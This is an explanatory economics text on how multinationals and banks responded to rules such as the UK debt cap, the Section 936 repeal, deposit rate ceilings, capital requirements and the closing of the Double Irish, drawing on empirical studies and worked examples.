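A multinational saves more tax by borrowing in a country with a high tax rate, because interest reduces its taxable profit there. From January 2010 to April 2017, the United Kingdom limited this with its worldwide debt cap, which stopped a group from deducting interest on any net British debt above 75 percent of its gross worldwide debt. A group with £90 million of net debt in Britain and £100 million of gross debt worldwide would be £15 million over the cap. It could meet the cap by cutting its net British debt to £75 million or by raising its gross worldwide debt to £120 million.

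Bilicka, Qi and Xing (2021), in *Real Responses to Anti-Tax Avoidance*, compared groups that failed the 75 percent test with groups that passed it, before and after the cap began. This helps to separate the cap's effect from that of other changes that affected both, such as Britain's gradual cut in its corporate tax rate from 28 to 20 percent. The groups that failed reduced their ratios by 29 percent on average, both by cutting debt in Britain and by increasing it worldwide. Their foreign subsidiaries borrowed more, especially in countries with higher tax rates than Britain's, where each pound of interest saves more tax.

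The affected groups also moved real operations. Over 2010–2014, they cut their total assets in Britain by 7.5 percent, their fixed assets by 11.4 percent and their employment by 3.9 percent, while expanding elsewhere. The size of the groups as a whole did not change significantly. The government began consulting on the rule in June 2007, so some groups may have started adjusting before 2010, in which case these figures are too low.

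Foreign-owned groups made the significant cuts in British operations. The British tax authority collected more tax from the affected domestic groups and no more from the foreign ones. Bilicka and colleagues attribute the difference to home bias, a preference for keeping business in one's own country. In support, they found that British groups with a weaker home bias did cut their British operations.

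A real response like this shows a trade-off between goals. The foreign groups gave up some of their presence in Britain, while the domestic groups kept theirs and paid more tax. But moving operations is weaker evidence of a goal specifically about tax than moving debt between subsidiaries, which has fewer explanations. The cap made it more expensive to finance a business in Britain, and a firm with no special interest in tax would also move some operations out of a country where its costs rose, whether because of a tax rule or higher rents.

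### The end of the Puerto Rico tax break

Until 1996, Section 936 of the US tax code gave American companies a credit that made the income of their Puerto Rican subsidiaries almost free of US tax. A drug company could develop a patent in the United States, deduct the cost there and, until Congress tightened the rules in the 1980s, assign the patent to a Puerto Rican subsidiary. The credits bore little relation to the jobs they were supposed to support. GAO calculated in 1993 that they came to about $25,000 per Puerto Rican worker, more than the average worker earned. According to Slemrod, estimates from firm-level data suggest that shifting income was the main reason US companies invested in Puerto Rico.

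Congress repealed the credit in 1996 and phased it out over ten years. *Unintended Consequences of Eliminating Tax Havens* (Suárez Serrato, 2018) compared companies that had used Section 936 with similar companies that had not. The two groups had followed similar trends before the repeal. The firms seem to have had little control over the timing, since the bill passed the House 414 to 10 and Suárez Serrato found no mention of it in lobbying records.

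The affected companies made up for only about 20 percent of what they lost, by claiming other tax credits more aggressively. They did not expand into other tax havens, probably because those havens only let companies postpone US tax, while Puerto Rico let them bring profits home at once without paying it. The affected companies' effective tax rate, the tax they paid divided by their profit, rose by 4.65 to 6 percentage points relative to other firms.

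They also reduced their investment worldwide by 10 percent and their employment in the rest of the United States by 6.7 percent, relative to the comparison firms, and a larger share of their remaining investment went abroad. Section 936 did not require anyone to invest on the mainland, but Suárez Serrato argues that access to a haven lowers the cost of investing in high-tax countries. Suppose a US project earns 10 percent before tax, the tax rate is 35 percent and the company needs 7 percent after tax. The project yields only 6.5 percent if all the profit is taxed, but 7.9 percent if the company can book 40 percent of the profit in Puerto Rico tax-free. The repeal pushed some projects of this kind below the return the company needed.

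The exact size of the effect is uncertain. A 2018 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Is eliminating corporate tax havens such a good idea?*, quotes the abstract of the first draft, which reported a 38 percent fall in domestic investment and a loss of 1.0 million jobs. The 2019 revision gives the smaller figures above, though they do not measure quite the same things. Suárez Serrato also expects real effects only where enforcement limits profit shifting. Firms that can move their paper profits to another haven have little reason to change anything else.

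US investment fell because the companies had lost a subsidy and dropped the projects that depended on it. This was a real change rather than relabeling, and it was not a way around the rule, since it did not restore the old tax rate. A firm that treated tax only as one cost among many would have done the same.

Such a cut can still look like a recovery if the analyst uses total tax paid. Suppose a company's tax bill rises from $10 million to $15 million when a tax break ends. It then closes a plant, earns less and pays $13 million. The formula gives a recovery share of 40 percent, even though the company pays the higher rate on everything it earns. Using the effective tax rate instead avoids this mistake.

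## Banks and capital requirements

US regulators have restricted banks closely since the Great Depression, so banks have a longer record of finding ways around rules than firms in most industries. These workarounds did not always recover the business the banks had lost.

### Deposit rate ceilings

A federal law of 1933 barred US banks from paying interest on demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, and required the Federal Reserve to cap rates on savings deposits. According to Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025), lawmakers acted partly on a theory that competition for deposits had caused the bank failures of the Depression. For about thirty years the ceilings made little difference. In 1955 the Treasury paid 1.75 percent on its short-term bills, while banks could pay savers up to 2.5 percent. By 1966 the Treasury was paying nearly 5 percent.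 The Fed kept raising the ceilings, but savers could often earn more elsewhere.

Banks looked for other ways to reward depositors. They offered check writing below cost and gave away toasters and umbrellas. Savings banks introduced interest-paying accounts that let customers write something very like a check. Large depositors could use Eurodollars, which are dollar deposits at banks outside the United States. The Boston Fed's *Competition & Opportunity* traces that market to the mid-1950s, when Soviet banks did not trust the US government with their dollars. Banks therefore did not have to invent this route. The market grew rapidly in the 1960s and 1970s, and *Near-Money Premiums, Monetary Policy, and the Integration of Money Markets* (Carlson and Wheelock, 2016) connects the growth to banks and investors looking for ways around regulation.

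Money market funds, which grew quickly in the 1970s, pool investors' money and lend it out for short periods. They paid market rates, kept each share at one dollar and let customers write checks. Because they were not banks, the ceilings on deposit interest rates did not apply to them. Savers who moved to a fund escaped the ceilings, but their banks lost the deposits. Koch (2015), in *Deposit Interest Rate Ceilings as Credit Supply Shifters*, found that banks' lending growth fell sharply when the ceilings were binding, so banks fell far short of replacing the money they lost.

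Congress voted in 1980 to phase out interest rate ceilings on savings deposits, and in 1982 it let banks offer accounts that paid market rates. The ban on paying interest on demand deposits lasted until 2011. By then it affected only business customers, and small banks generally worried about losing it because it spared them from competing for those customers on price. It would therefore be wrong to assume that every bank wants to escape every banking rule.

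### Kane's cycle

In *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (2013), the economist Edward Kane described this history as a loop in which regulators impose a rule, firms find a way around it, and regulators respond with a new rule, which starts the next round. He took the pattern from Hegel's dialectic and argued that it never settles. Firms move quickly and creatively, while new regulation usually takes a long time. In the earlier *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, he suggested that bank managers adapt more efficiently than the agencies that supervise them, so banks respond sooner than regulators when conditions change fast.

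One of Kane's examples shows why firms benefit from acting early. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation insures each customer's deposits at a bank only up to a limit. A company called Promontory built a network that splits a large deposit among many banks, so that a single customer could have up to $50 million insured. More than 3,000 institutions joined. Kane thinks a product this common acquires something like squatter's rights, because officials hesitate to undo it. A firm that finds a way around a rule and uses it early and on a large scale may therefore be able to keep using it even after regulators understand it.

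The cycle describes the deposit ceilings well, but it is hard to test because any quiet period can be treated as a pause before the next round of avoidance. It also doesn't explain why one bank finds a way around a rule while another bank under the same rule does nothing. The evidence on capital requirements can help with both problems.

### What a capital requirement costs

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, including deposits, and partly with capital, which is mostly its shareholders' money. Capital takes losses first, so a bank with more of it can lose more before it fails to repay depositors.

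International rules have required capital of at least 8 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. A $100 loan at full risk weight needs $8 of capital, and the bank can borrow the other $92. At a weight of 50 percent, the same loan needs $4. Shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do. If the gap is 5 percentage points, the $8 of capital costs the bank 40 cents a year more than borrowing $8 would. The bank saves that 40 cents if it can keep the loan's risk and profit without holding the capital.

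### Conduits

Before the 2008 financial crisis, large banks used conduits to avoid capital requirements. A conduit is a company that a bank sets up to buy loans and securities, which typically mature in three to five years. It pays for them by selling commercial paper, a short-term IOU usually due within 30 days. When the paper falls due, the conduit sells new paper to repay the old. The main buyers were money market funds, which had themselves grown as a way around the ceilings on deposit interest rates.

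The buyers regarded the paper as safe because a bank guaranteed it. The amount of capital the bank needed depended on how it worded the guarantee. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied the conduits that the rating agency Moody's rated from 2001 to 2009, which was effectively all of them, and found four types of guarantee:

| Guarantee | When the bank repays investors | US capital per $100, before July 2004 | Share of paper, January 2007 | Share in default by December 2008 |
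|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Always | $8 | 13% | 0% |
| Liquidity | Unless the conduit's assets are in default | $0 | 61% | 0% |
| Extendible notes | As above, but the conduit can first delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | $0 | 19% | 7.4% |
| Structured investment vehicle | As with liquidity, but the conduit also issues longer-term debt with no guarantee | $0 | 7% | 16.6% |

A liquidity guarantee formally protected investors only against a shortage of buyers, but in practice it also covered bad loans because of how the banks defined default. Most counted an asset as in default only when its rating fell below investment grade or late payments passed a set level. Ratings and late payments change slowly, and half of the paper was due within 28 days. Worried investors could therefore stop buying new paper, wait for the old paper to mature and collect from the bank before any asset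 was officially in default. The bank kept almost all the risk of the $100 loan, while its capital requirement fell from $8 to zero.

By July 2007 conduits had $1.3 trillion of commercial paper outstanding. Acharya and colleagues estimate that Deutsche Bank and Bank of New York Mellon, the two banks they cite that reported conduit revenue separately, each earned about 10 cents a year per $100. A full capital requirement would have cost 40 cents, leaving a loss of 30 cents. The calculation is rough because it uses only two banks, ignores running costs and assumes the 5-point gap. But the ratio of cost to revenue would have to be off by a factor of four for conduits to break even without the capital saving.

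Commercial banks, which face the strictest capital rules in finance, sponsored 74 percent of asset-backed commercial paper. Acharya and colleagues compared 126 US and European banks with more than $50 billion of assets between 2000 and 2006, and found that banks with less equity per dollar of assets sponsored more commercial paper with liquidity guarantees. Such commercial paper averaged 25 percent of a bank's equity, and was about 10 percentage points lower when the bank's equity ratio was one standard deviation higher. Commercial paper with credit guarantees, which gave investors nearly the same protection but saved no capital, showed no such relationship. This suggests the banks wanted to save capital, because a bank that simply liked running conduits would have had no reason to treat the two guarantees differently.

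Regulators watched the official Tier 1 ratio, which compares a bank's highest-quality capital with its risk-weighted assets. This ratio had only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship to conduit use, as one would expect if banks were using conduits to hold it steady.

### The rule changes of 2003 and 2004

The collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden debt in similar vehicles, created an obstacle that the banks had not chosen. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting rules, began a review in 2001 and in January 2003 directed companies to include such vehicles on their own balance sheets. This threatened the banks because US rules also require a minimum ratio of Tier 1 capital to total assets, without risk weights.

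A bank could keep a conduit off its books under an exemption if it sold the conduit's expected loss to someone else. The assets had rarely defaulted in the past, so the expected loss was tiny. By one industry estimate, the notes that covered it came to about 10 cents per $100 of assets. Bank of America's largest conduit sold such notes in October 2003. Citibank restructured two conduits with $93 billion of paper and kept less than $1 billion of their assets on its balance sheet. This is close to an ideal perturbation test, because within a year of the rule change the banks had found a cheap new way to keep the conduits off their books.

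The growth that followed is weaker evidence that banks were pursuing a goal, because regulators had lifted the threat of stricter rules and the banks did not have to get around them. The amount of paper outstanding stayed flat from late 2001 to late 2004, while the rules were in doubt. In July 2004 the US bank regulators permanently excluded conduit assets from risk-weighted assets and set the capital requirement for liquidity guarantees at a tenth of the normal one, or 80 cents per $100 guaranteed. Commercial banks' paper with liquidity guarantees then rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. The housing boom may have helped too, though mortgage companies and structured finance firms, which stood to save less capital, did not increase their use of liquidity guarantees.

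Spain and Portugal required the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, but they suggest that the cycle Kane describes can stop for a particular product when the rule covers the substitute from the start. Spanish banks may have found a different product.

### Who bore the losses

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds that had invested in mortgage securities, and buyers began to refuse new conduit paper. The amount outstanding fell to $833 billion by December. Investors with credit or liquidity guarantees got all their money back, and only 2.5 percent of all paper defaulted. The sponsoring banks had to take on the assets. Acharya and colleagues put their losses at $68 billion if the assets lost 5 percent of their value and $204 billion if they lost 15 percent,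 compared with $1.7 billion to $5.2 billion for outside investors. Nobody published the real loss rates, so these figures are a better guide to how losses were split between banks and investors than to the total.

Sachsen Landesbank, a German regional bank, had $12.5 billion of conduit paper and $1.3 billion of capital. It could not honor its guarantees and needed a bailout by August 17. Most sponsors were less exposed. Under full capital requirements, the 30 largest would have needed about $69 billion more capital, or 6 percent more than they had. They could probably have raised it. Their choice is therefore more informative about whether firms pursue goals, because they were avoiding a moderate cost rather than trying to survive.

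### Banks that left the opportunity alone

Conduits had high fixed costs, so only very large banks used them. Trust-preferred securities were available to almost every US bank. *Why Don't All Banks Practice Regulatory Arbitrage?* (Boyson, Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2015) covers 857 publicly traded bank holding companies from 1996 to 2012. Only 25 of them used conduits, while 518 issued trust-preferred securities.

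To issue trust preferred securities, a bank holding company sets up a trust. The trust sells, say, $10 million of preferred securities to investors and lends the money to the holding company. The holding company pays tax-deductible interest on the loan, which the trust passes on to the investors as dividends. In substance the holding company has borrowed $10 million that it must repay within 30 or 40 years. From October 1996 the Federal Reserve counted the money as Tier 1 capital, up to a limit. It would not have counted the same loan if the company had borrowed directly from investors.

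Other companies had issued these securities since 1993, but banks issued none until the Fed's decision. Every issue included a clause that let the company buy the securities back early if they stopped counting as capital. Once new issues stopped counting in September 2010, no holding company with more than $500 million of assets sold any. It is hard to think of a reason other than capital rules for banks to start and stop issuing them on those dates.

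Yet 339 of the 857 companies, about 40 percent, never issued trust-preferred securities. Boyson and colleagues argue that these banks had little to gain. A bank with loyal customers and cheap deposits has a valuable business to protect, so it prefers to hold more capital than the minimum. If it wanted more debt, it could simply borrow. A bank with a less valuable business wants more risk than the rules allow. As this account predicts, banks with a lower market value relative to their assets, or with a lower Tier 1 ratio, relied more on trust-preferred securities. The same pattern holds for individual banks over time.

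Two popular explanations fit the evidence less well. The pattern barely changed when Boyson and colleagues left out banks with more than $50 billion of assets, although it should have depended on the biggest banks if the main motive had been the expectation of a government rescue. Use of the securities also rose with managers' share ownership, whereas it should have been highest where managers owned few shares if they had been taking risks with other people's money.

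A bank with capital well above its minimum is not restricted by the rule, so its inaction is no evidence about what it would do if it were. This reasoning could become circular, because nobody can directly observe how much risk a bank wants, and an analyst could explain away any inactive bank by calling it unrestricted. Boyson and colleagues reduce this problem by using measures of restriction that do not depend on whether the bank issued the securities, though they concede that the measures are imprecise.

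All the banks that sponsored conduits also issued trust-preferred securities. Conduits reduced the assets that count in the capital ratio, while the securities increased the capital that counts. Using both is stronger evidence than using either alone that these banks were pursuing a high ratio at low cost.

### Synthetic risk transfers after 2008

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis, stopped holding companies with more than $15 billion of assets from counting trust-preferred securities as Tier 1 capital. Regulators in many countries adopted Basel III, a set of international standards that includes a minimum ratio of capital to total assets. They believed this leverage ratio would be harder to get around than risk weights.

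Banks can lower their risk-weighted assets under the new rules with a synthetic risk transfer. The bank pays an investor, such as a pension or investment fund, a regular fee to cover the first losses on a pool of loans. The loans stay on the bank's balance sheet, and the bank usually covers any further losses itself. This arrangement moves risk to outsiders, unlike a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, so it is closer to a real response than to relabeling.

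Banks worldwide transferred the risk on more than €1 trillion of assets this way between 2016 and 2024, according to an International Monetary Fund estimate cited in *Synthetic, but How Much Risk Transfer?* (Osberghaus and Schepens, 2025). Euro area banks alone had more than €300 billion of corporate loans covered in 2024, five times as much as in 2018. The US market was smaller but growing fast.

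Osberghaus and Schepens use an example to show how a bank can end up with less protection even though it has sold risk. A bank has two €100 loans that are equally risky, but loan A has a risk weight of 40 percent and loan B has 60 percent. With €10 of capital, the bank's capital ratio is 10 percent of its €100 of risk-weighted assets, and its leverage ratio is 10/200, or 5 percent. The bank transfers the risk of loan B, which leaves €40 of risk-weighted assets. It can then make a new €150 loan at a 40 percent weight and return to a 10 percent capital ratio. But it now carries the risk of €250 of loans on the same €10, and its leverage ratio, which still counts loan B, is 10/350, or 2.9 percent. If it had transferred loan A instead, it would have freed less capital and would not have ended up with less capital against the risk it carries.

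Osberghaus and Schepens used a threshold in European rules to test whether banks choose to transfer the risk of loans whose capital requirements are high relative to their actual risk. A loan's risk weight jumps by about 15 percentage points when the borrower's revenue passes €50 million, although a firm just above that line is no riskier than one just below it. The jump made banks up to 70 percent more likely to transfer a loan's risk. After the transfers, as with the conduits, banks lent more and their leverage ratios fell, while their Tier 1 ratios did not change.

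Once banks had transferred a firm's loan, they updated their estimates of the firm's default risk 12 to 25 percent less often, compared with other banks lending to the same firm. They were also more likely to sell the risk to investors they lent to, so some of it may return to the banking system. The evidence on this point comes from few transactions, and the investors' bank loans were only 4 percent of their assets.

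Banks can also meet a minimum leverage ratio by timing their loans. Suppose the minimum is 3 percent and the regulator measures the ratio on the last day of each quarter. The bank in the example could let €17 of short-term loans mature that day and replace them the next morning. It would meet the minimum in its quarterly accounts but fall below it on most days.

### When the business leaves the bank

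Since 2008, mortgage companies and private credit funds have made many loans that banks might once have made. Capital rules are one possible reason, and cheaper technology is another. A bank that loses a loan also loses the profit, but it can recover part of it by lending to the fund that made the loan. The bank earns interest from the fund, and the fund's investors keep the rest. Osberghaus and Schepens cite evidence that banks lend more to nonbanks after a shock to their own capital.

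The recovery share therefore depends on whose costs and profits it includes. Under the deposit ceilings, savers recovered more than banks did, because money market funds took much of the business. With conduits, the banks kept both the business and the risk. Synthetic transfers fall in between, since the bank keeps the customer but pays part of the loan's return to whoever covers the first losses.

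| Question | Conduits | European capital rules after 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the rule block? | Holding loans with little capital | The same, with a higher weight once a borrower's revenue passes €50 million |
| What result was sought? | More lending per dollar of capital | More lending per euro of capital |
| What replaced the old route? | Off-balance-sheet vehicles with liquidity guarantees | Paying investors to cover first losses, especially on loans with high weights for their risk |
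| How fast? | Within a year of the 2003 accounting directive | Gradually, with fivefold growth from 2018 to 2024 |
| How fully? | All of the requirement before July 2004 and 90% after it, ignoring running costs | Unknown overall; the €50 million notch alone saved the median bank an estimated 3% of its capital in 2023 |
| At what cost? | To sponsors, perhaps $68–204 billion in losses; to governments, bailouts | To banks, fees to investors; to others, less monitoring of borrowers and thinner cushions |

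## Multinationals after the Double Irish and the 2017 US tax reform

Multinational companies can save tax by changing which country a profit belongs to, much as banks save capital by changing how they hold a loan. This is easiest when the profit comes from software, patents or brands, because a company can move those abroad by signing a contract. The best-known route for American technology and drug companies ran through Ireland. Ireland closed it in stages between 2015 and 2020, and in 2017 Congress rewrote the US rules on foreign profit. Because the two changes overlapped, it is often hard to tell which one a company was responding to.

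### How the Double Irish worked

The Double Irish used two companies registered in Ireland. Suppose a US software company wants to sell abroad.

1. It transfers the right to use its software outside the United States to the first Irish company, the holder. The holder's directors run it from Bermuda, which has no corporate income tax.
2. The second Irish company, the seller, operates from Dublin and takes in $100 from customers.
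3. The seller pays the holder a royalty of $80 and deducts it. Ignoring other costs, it has $20 of profit and pays Irish tax at 12.5 percent, or $2.50.
4. The holder receives the $80 and pays no tax on it.

Without the royalty, the Irish tax would have been $12.50. Bunn's *New Research Shows Major Changes for U.S. Companies Earning Profits from Ireland* quotes International Monetary Fund researchers explaining the last step. Ireland treated the holder as Bermudan because its managers ran it from Bermuda, while the United States treated it as Irish because it was registered in Ireland.

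The company could postpone the 35 percent US tax on the $80 until it brought the money home. Congress had long taxed some easily moved income, such as interest, immediately, but US regulations let a company treat its subsidiaries as if they were not separate, so a payment from one to another could be ignored for US tax purposes.

Apple began using a Double Irish in the late 1980s, according to *The End of the Double Irish*, a Penn Wharton Budget Model analysis by Boller, Luo and Sun. They could not observe the structure directly, so they counted companies that reported at least two Irish subsidiaries. By 2020 these companies earned over 60 percent of US multinationals' pretax income. Some of them surely had two Irish subsidiaries for other reasons.

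### Ireland closes one route and widens another

In 2014, under pressure from abroad, Ireland changed its residence rule so that companies registered there from January 1, 2015 would normally count as Irish for tax purposes. Companies registered earlier remained under the old rule until the end of 2020.

The exception was for companies that a tax treaty assigned to another country. Ireland's treaty with Malta did this for Irish-registered companies whose directors managed them from Malta, and certain payments to such a company escaped tax if they never arrived in Malta. Advisers were discussing this version of the Double Irish, called the Single Malt, within weeks of the 2014 announcement, according to RTÉ's *Agreement to shut down 'Single Malt' tax loophole reached*. The charity Christian Aid Ireland (2022) says that it could produce the same tax result as the original.

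The charity searched company registers and found at least four multinationals that had set up such structures since October 2014. The Irish Times' *Multinationals are using a new structure to avoid tax in Ireland* names Microsoft, its subsidiary LinkedIn and a company in the Allergan drug group. The registers don't show how much tax the structures saved, but they do show how little a firm had to change. Teleflex, a US maker of medical devices, set up an Irish company in October 2017. The Irish Times' *Ireland's 'single malt' still aiding tax avoidance* reports that the Irish company's three Irish directors resigned the following June and two Maltese directors took over.

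The Irish and Maltese authorities agreed in November 2018 that such a company would count as Irish. In a written answer to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2018), Ireland's finance minister expected the change to take effect for accounting periods from November 2019. Advisers took weeks to find a replacement and the government took about five years to close it, much as one would expect from Kane's account of regulation. Even then the closure was incomplete. Hubert (2022) reported in *Full coverage* that Abbott Laboratories had reorganized a diagnostics business across Ireland and Malta shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, and that half a billion of profit was taxed at 4 percent. He found that Microchip, Tencent and Lufthansa also used the two countries to pay around 5 percent on some of their Irish income.

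The Irish government itself provided the other main replacement for the Double Irish. Since 2009, a company that buys intellectual property has been able to deduct the purchase price from the income the property earns. These deductions, called capital allowances, could at first cover no more than 80 percent of that income in any year. The 2014 law that ended the Double Irish also raised the cap to 100 percent, starting in 2015. When a member of parliament asked whether the two changes were linked, the minister answered that the purpose was to make Ireland competitive with other countries (Oireachtas, *Tax Code*, 2018). Companies claimed so much in 2015 that a 2017 law restored the 80 percent cap.

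With the 80 percent cap, allowances can cover $64 of the $80 that used to go to Bermuda. Irish tax on the other $16 is $2, or 2.5 percent of the $80. The cap only delays the deductions, but they run out once the company has written off what it paid.

Both replacements are evidence that firms wanted low taxes, but the Malta version is better evidence that they would look for a new route, because advisers had to find the gap in a treaty. The government that closed the old route pointed firms to capital allowances.

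### The 2017 US reform and its 2025 revision

The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 lowered the US corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent and ended companies' ability to postpone US tax on foreign profit. It also imposed a one-time tax on profits they had built up abroad. Three other provisions changed where it is profitable to hold intellectual property.

The first is a minimum tax on foreign intangible income, known as GILTI. The name is misleading because the law treats all of the foreign subsidiaries' profit above a 10 percent return on their buildings and equipment as intangible income, whatever its source. If subsidiaries earn $100 million and own $200 million of buildings and equipment, $80 million counts as intangible income. The law originally taxed half of that amount at 21 percent, so the effective rate was 10.5 percent. A company could subtract from this tax 80 percent of the foreign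 tax it had paid on the same income.

The second is a deduction for a US company's foreign-derived intangible income (FDII), such as royalties from abroad on a patent it holds at home. It lowered the tax rate on that income to 13.125 percent. The third, the base erosion and anti-abuse tax (BEAT), makes large payers of interest and royalties to foreign affiliates recalculate their tax at 10 percent with those payments added back to income. Payments for goods are exempt, so a company may avoid the BEAT by including the cost of a patent in a product's price.

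The minimum tax was weaker than its rate suggests because companies calculated it on their total foreign income. Suppose a company earns $100 in Bermuda, where it pays no tax, and $100 in a country that taxes it at 30 percent. The minimum tax on the $200 is $21. The company can subtract 80 percent of the $30 it paid, or $24, so it owes no minimum tax and its Bermuda profit stays untaxed. If Congress had applied the minimum country by country, the company would owe $10.50 on the Bermuda profit. Clausing (2020) estimated in *Profit Shifting Before and After the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act* that the minimum tax would eventually cut the profits US firms book in havens by 12 to 16 percent, and that a country-by-country version would cut them by 23 to 31 percent.

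The Congressional Research Service's *Changes To International Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) sets out how a law passed in 2025 changed these rates:

| Provision | Rate, 2018–2025 | Rate the 2017 law had planned from 2026 | Rate under the 2025 law, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum tax on foreign intangible income | 10.5% | 13.125% | 12.6% |
| Tax on exports based on US-held intangibles | 13.125% | 16.4% | 14% |
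| Tax on income with affiliate payments added back | 10% | 12.5% | 10.5% |

The 2025 law also ended the exemption for buildings and equipment and let companies subtract 90 percent of foreign tax instead of 80. Whether it raised taxes depends on the baseline. The new deductions behind the first two rows bring in $55 billion more over ten years than the 2025 rates would have, but $86.9 billion less than the planned rates would have. An analyst who uses the change as a test must decide which set of rates companies expected, since their planning for 2026 presumably began before the law passed.

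### What each route cost

The rates below are for income from a license that a US company uses to sell abroad. They leave out the exemption for buildings and equipment and assume the company has no unused foreign tax credits.

| Where the company books the license income | Before 2018, with US tax postponed | From 2018, including the US minimum tax |
|---|---|---|
| Bermuda, through a Double Irish | 0% | 10.5% |
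| An Irish company managed from Malta | 0% | 10.5% |
| Ireland, with allowances at the 80% cap | 2.5% | 11% |
| Ireland, at the ordinary rate | 12.5% | 13% |
| The United States | 35% | 13.1% |

Before 2018, the closing of the Double Irish would have added 12.5 percentage points to a company's tax rate. The Malta version avoided all of that increase, and the allowances avoided 80 percent of it. From 2018, the same Irish rule added only 2.5 points, because the company could subtract most of its Irish tax from the US minimum tax. Holding the license in the United States had been by far the worst choice, but it was now within about 2.6 points of the best.

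The blog Economic Incentives (2021) traced Google's response through the accounts of its parent, Alphabet. At the end of 2019, a year before the Irish deadline, Google began licensing its technology from the United States instead of Bermuda. In 2020 it reported $37.5 billion of its $48 billion profit as domestic, whereas up to 2019 it had reported more than half as foreign. Lower rates on foreign income cut its effective tax rate by 4.9 percentage points in 2019. In 2020 they cut it by 0.3 points and the export deduction cut it by 3.0. Together they cut it by 1.6 points less than foreign rates alone had in 2019.

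Google could have moved the license to Ireland and paid about 11 percent tax. Economic Incentives suggests that the company may not have had enough staff and activity there to justify such a large profit to tax authorities in its customers' countries. A drug company with a multibillion-euro factory in Ireland could justify one more easily. Since 2015, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had been pressing governments to tie profits to real activity, which also made it hard to justify profits in a Bermuda company with no staff.

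Google's 13.1 percent is a recovery share of about zero if C1, the rate the company would have paid had it carried on unchanged, is the ordinary Irish rate of 13 percent. But Ireland taxes passive income at 25 percent, and if it had classed the royalties that way, C1 would have been 25 percent and the recovery share about 82 percent. In either case, Google did not take the route with the lowest tax. It seems to have accepted a couple of extra points of tax in return for fewer disputes, as a firm would if low tax were one of several things it wanted.

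### What happened to profits overall

Few other companies moved as much profit as Google. Garcia-Bernardo, Janský and Zucman (2026), in *Did the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Reduce Profit Shifting*, compared four sources on the profits of US firms: national accounts, a government survey of multinationals, company accounts and the country-by-country reports that large firms file with the tax authority. In all four, the share of profit booked abroad fell by 1 to 5 percentage points between 2017 and 2020. The share of that foreign profit booked in tax havens stayed at around 50 percent, although havens had only 4 to 9 percent of the firms' foreign employees.

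Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues then looked for the companies behind the fall. Of 219 large, profitable listed firms, 23 had a sustained drop of more than 20 percentage points in the foreign share of their profit. The researchers read these firms' annual reports and found that six of them, Alphabet, Cisco, Facebook, Microsoft, Nike and Qualcomm, had almost certainly reduced their foreign share by moving intellectual property to the United States. They found some evidence of a change in profit shifting at six other firms and none at the remaining eleven. If the first six had kept their old foreign shares, the foreign share for all US corporations would have been 2.8 percentage points higher in 2020. A handful of firms account for most of the change, while the foreign share changed little at about 90 percent of large firms.

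A flat haven share is hard to interpret as a test result, because firms may have replaced a lost haven structure with another or had no need to do anything. The second explanation is likely for many of them, since the 10.5 percent rate on haven profit was still half the US rate, and some owed less after subtracting foreign taxes. There was some movement between havens, with the Cayman Islands losing share and Ireland, Singapore, Bermuda and Jersey gaining it. Apple, which had moved its strategy to Jersey after the Irish crackdown, may account for part of Jersey's increase.

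The main figures stop in 2020, when older companies could still use a Double Irish, so they mostly miss the response to the Irish deadline. Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues think that Alphabet would probably have left Bermuda even without the US reform, though the reform may explain why it chose the United States. They conclude that the fall in the foreign share overstates the reform's effect.

### How researchers estimate shifted profit

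Some of the profit in tax havens comes from real production, such as Ireland's drug factories. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022) estimated the shifted part in *The Missing Profits of Nations* by comparing how much profit foreign-owned and local companies make for each dollar of wages. Local companies in havens make about 30 to 40 cents, while foreign companies in Ireland make $8. For example, if the foreign companies pay $10 billion in wages and book $80 billion in profit, and local companies make 35 cents per dollar of wages, the method counts $3.5 billion as normal profit and the other $76.5 billion as shifted.

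Multinationals shifted an estimated $616 billion of profit to 41 havens in 2015, or 36 percent of all the profit they made outside their home countries. US firms shifted more than half of their foreign profit, and other firms about a quarter. Without the shifting, profits would have been about 20 percent higher in the high-tax countries of the European Union and about 10 percent higher in the United States.

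The method is right only if foreign and local companies would otherwise be equally profitable. This requires that more machinery per worker does not raise profit relative to wages, that both kinds of company face similar competition, and that local companies do not also shift profit in. Tørsløv and colleagues checked this using US firms' subsidiaries. In 2015, subsidiaries in havens made $3.46 of profit per dollar of wages and those elsewhere made 46 cents, although the two groups had been equally profitable in the 1960s and 1970s. Most of the gap remained after they allowed for industry, equipment and research spending. The check is limited because the data separate only seven havens or groups of havens and the gap was not statistically significant before 2014. Less favorable assumptions about machinery and competition could also move the estimate, and 43 percent is their upper bound.

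Economists' main objection to estimates of haven profit is double counting. In *Double counting accounting*, Blouin and Robinson (2020) argue that researchers misread how US statistics treat subsidiaries that a company owns through other subsidiaries. Suppose a US parent owns a Dutch company, which owns a Bermuda company that earns $100. If the Dutch company's accounts also include the $100 as income from its investment, a researcher who adds up the profits reported in the two countries finds $200 of haven profit.

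The double-counting objection was partly right. Clausing acknowledges that an adjustment in her earlier work may have inflated her figures, and her revised estimates of the tax that governments lost to US firms in 2017 range from $61 billion to $141 billion, depending on the data and method. But Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues used a measure from the government survey that leaves out income from other subsidiaries, and still found that havens accounted for about 45 percent of US firms' foreign profit. Tørsløv and colleagues also reached a similar global total from separate data on havens' unusually large service exports and interest receipts. Double counting therefore affects the size of the estimates more than the conclusion that profit shifting is large.

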